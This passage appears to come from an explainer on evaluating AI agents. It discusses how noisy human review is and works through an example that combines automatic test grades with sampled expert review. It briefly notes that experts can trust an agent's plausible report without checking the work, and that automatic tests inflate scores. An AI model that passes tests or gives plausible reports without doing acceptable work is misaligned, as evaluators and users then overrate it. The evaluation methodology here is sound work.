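Human judgment is closer to what users want, but it is noisy. Maintainers in METR's study rejected about a third of the human-written changes that their own projects had accepted. The setup may explain some of these rejections, since the maintainers could not run the usual automated checks and the issues were old. But they rated most of the human-written changes as at least 80% of the way to being acceptable, which suggests that much of the disagreement was about finishing touches.

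In the web-agent study, two experts agreed on 89.3% of a sample of trajectories. If their mistakes were independent and equally common, each expert would have been wrong about 6% of the time. But the agreement rate doesn't measure mistakes that both experts make, such as trusting a plausible report without checking the work behind it.

Reviews by experts are also expensive, so evaluators can rarely afford enough of them to detect small differences. A cheaper approach is to grade every trial automatically and have people review a random sample of the passes and failures. Suppose an agent passes the automatic test in 60% of 400 trials. Reviewers look at 80 of the passes and accept half, then look at 25 of the failures and accept one, or 4%. The estimated rate of acceptable work is

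0.6 × 0.5 + 0.4 × 0.04 = 32%

The estimate measures acceptable work, but its 95% interval is about ±8 points, compared with ±5 for the automatic score of 60%. Without the automatic grades, reviewers would have to check about 140 randomly chosen trials to get an interval of ±8 points. The automatic test may inflate one agent's score more than another's, so to compare two agents this way, the evaluator has to sample trials from both and hide from the reviewers which agent did the work.
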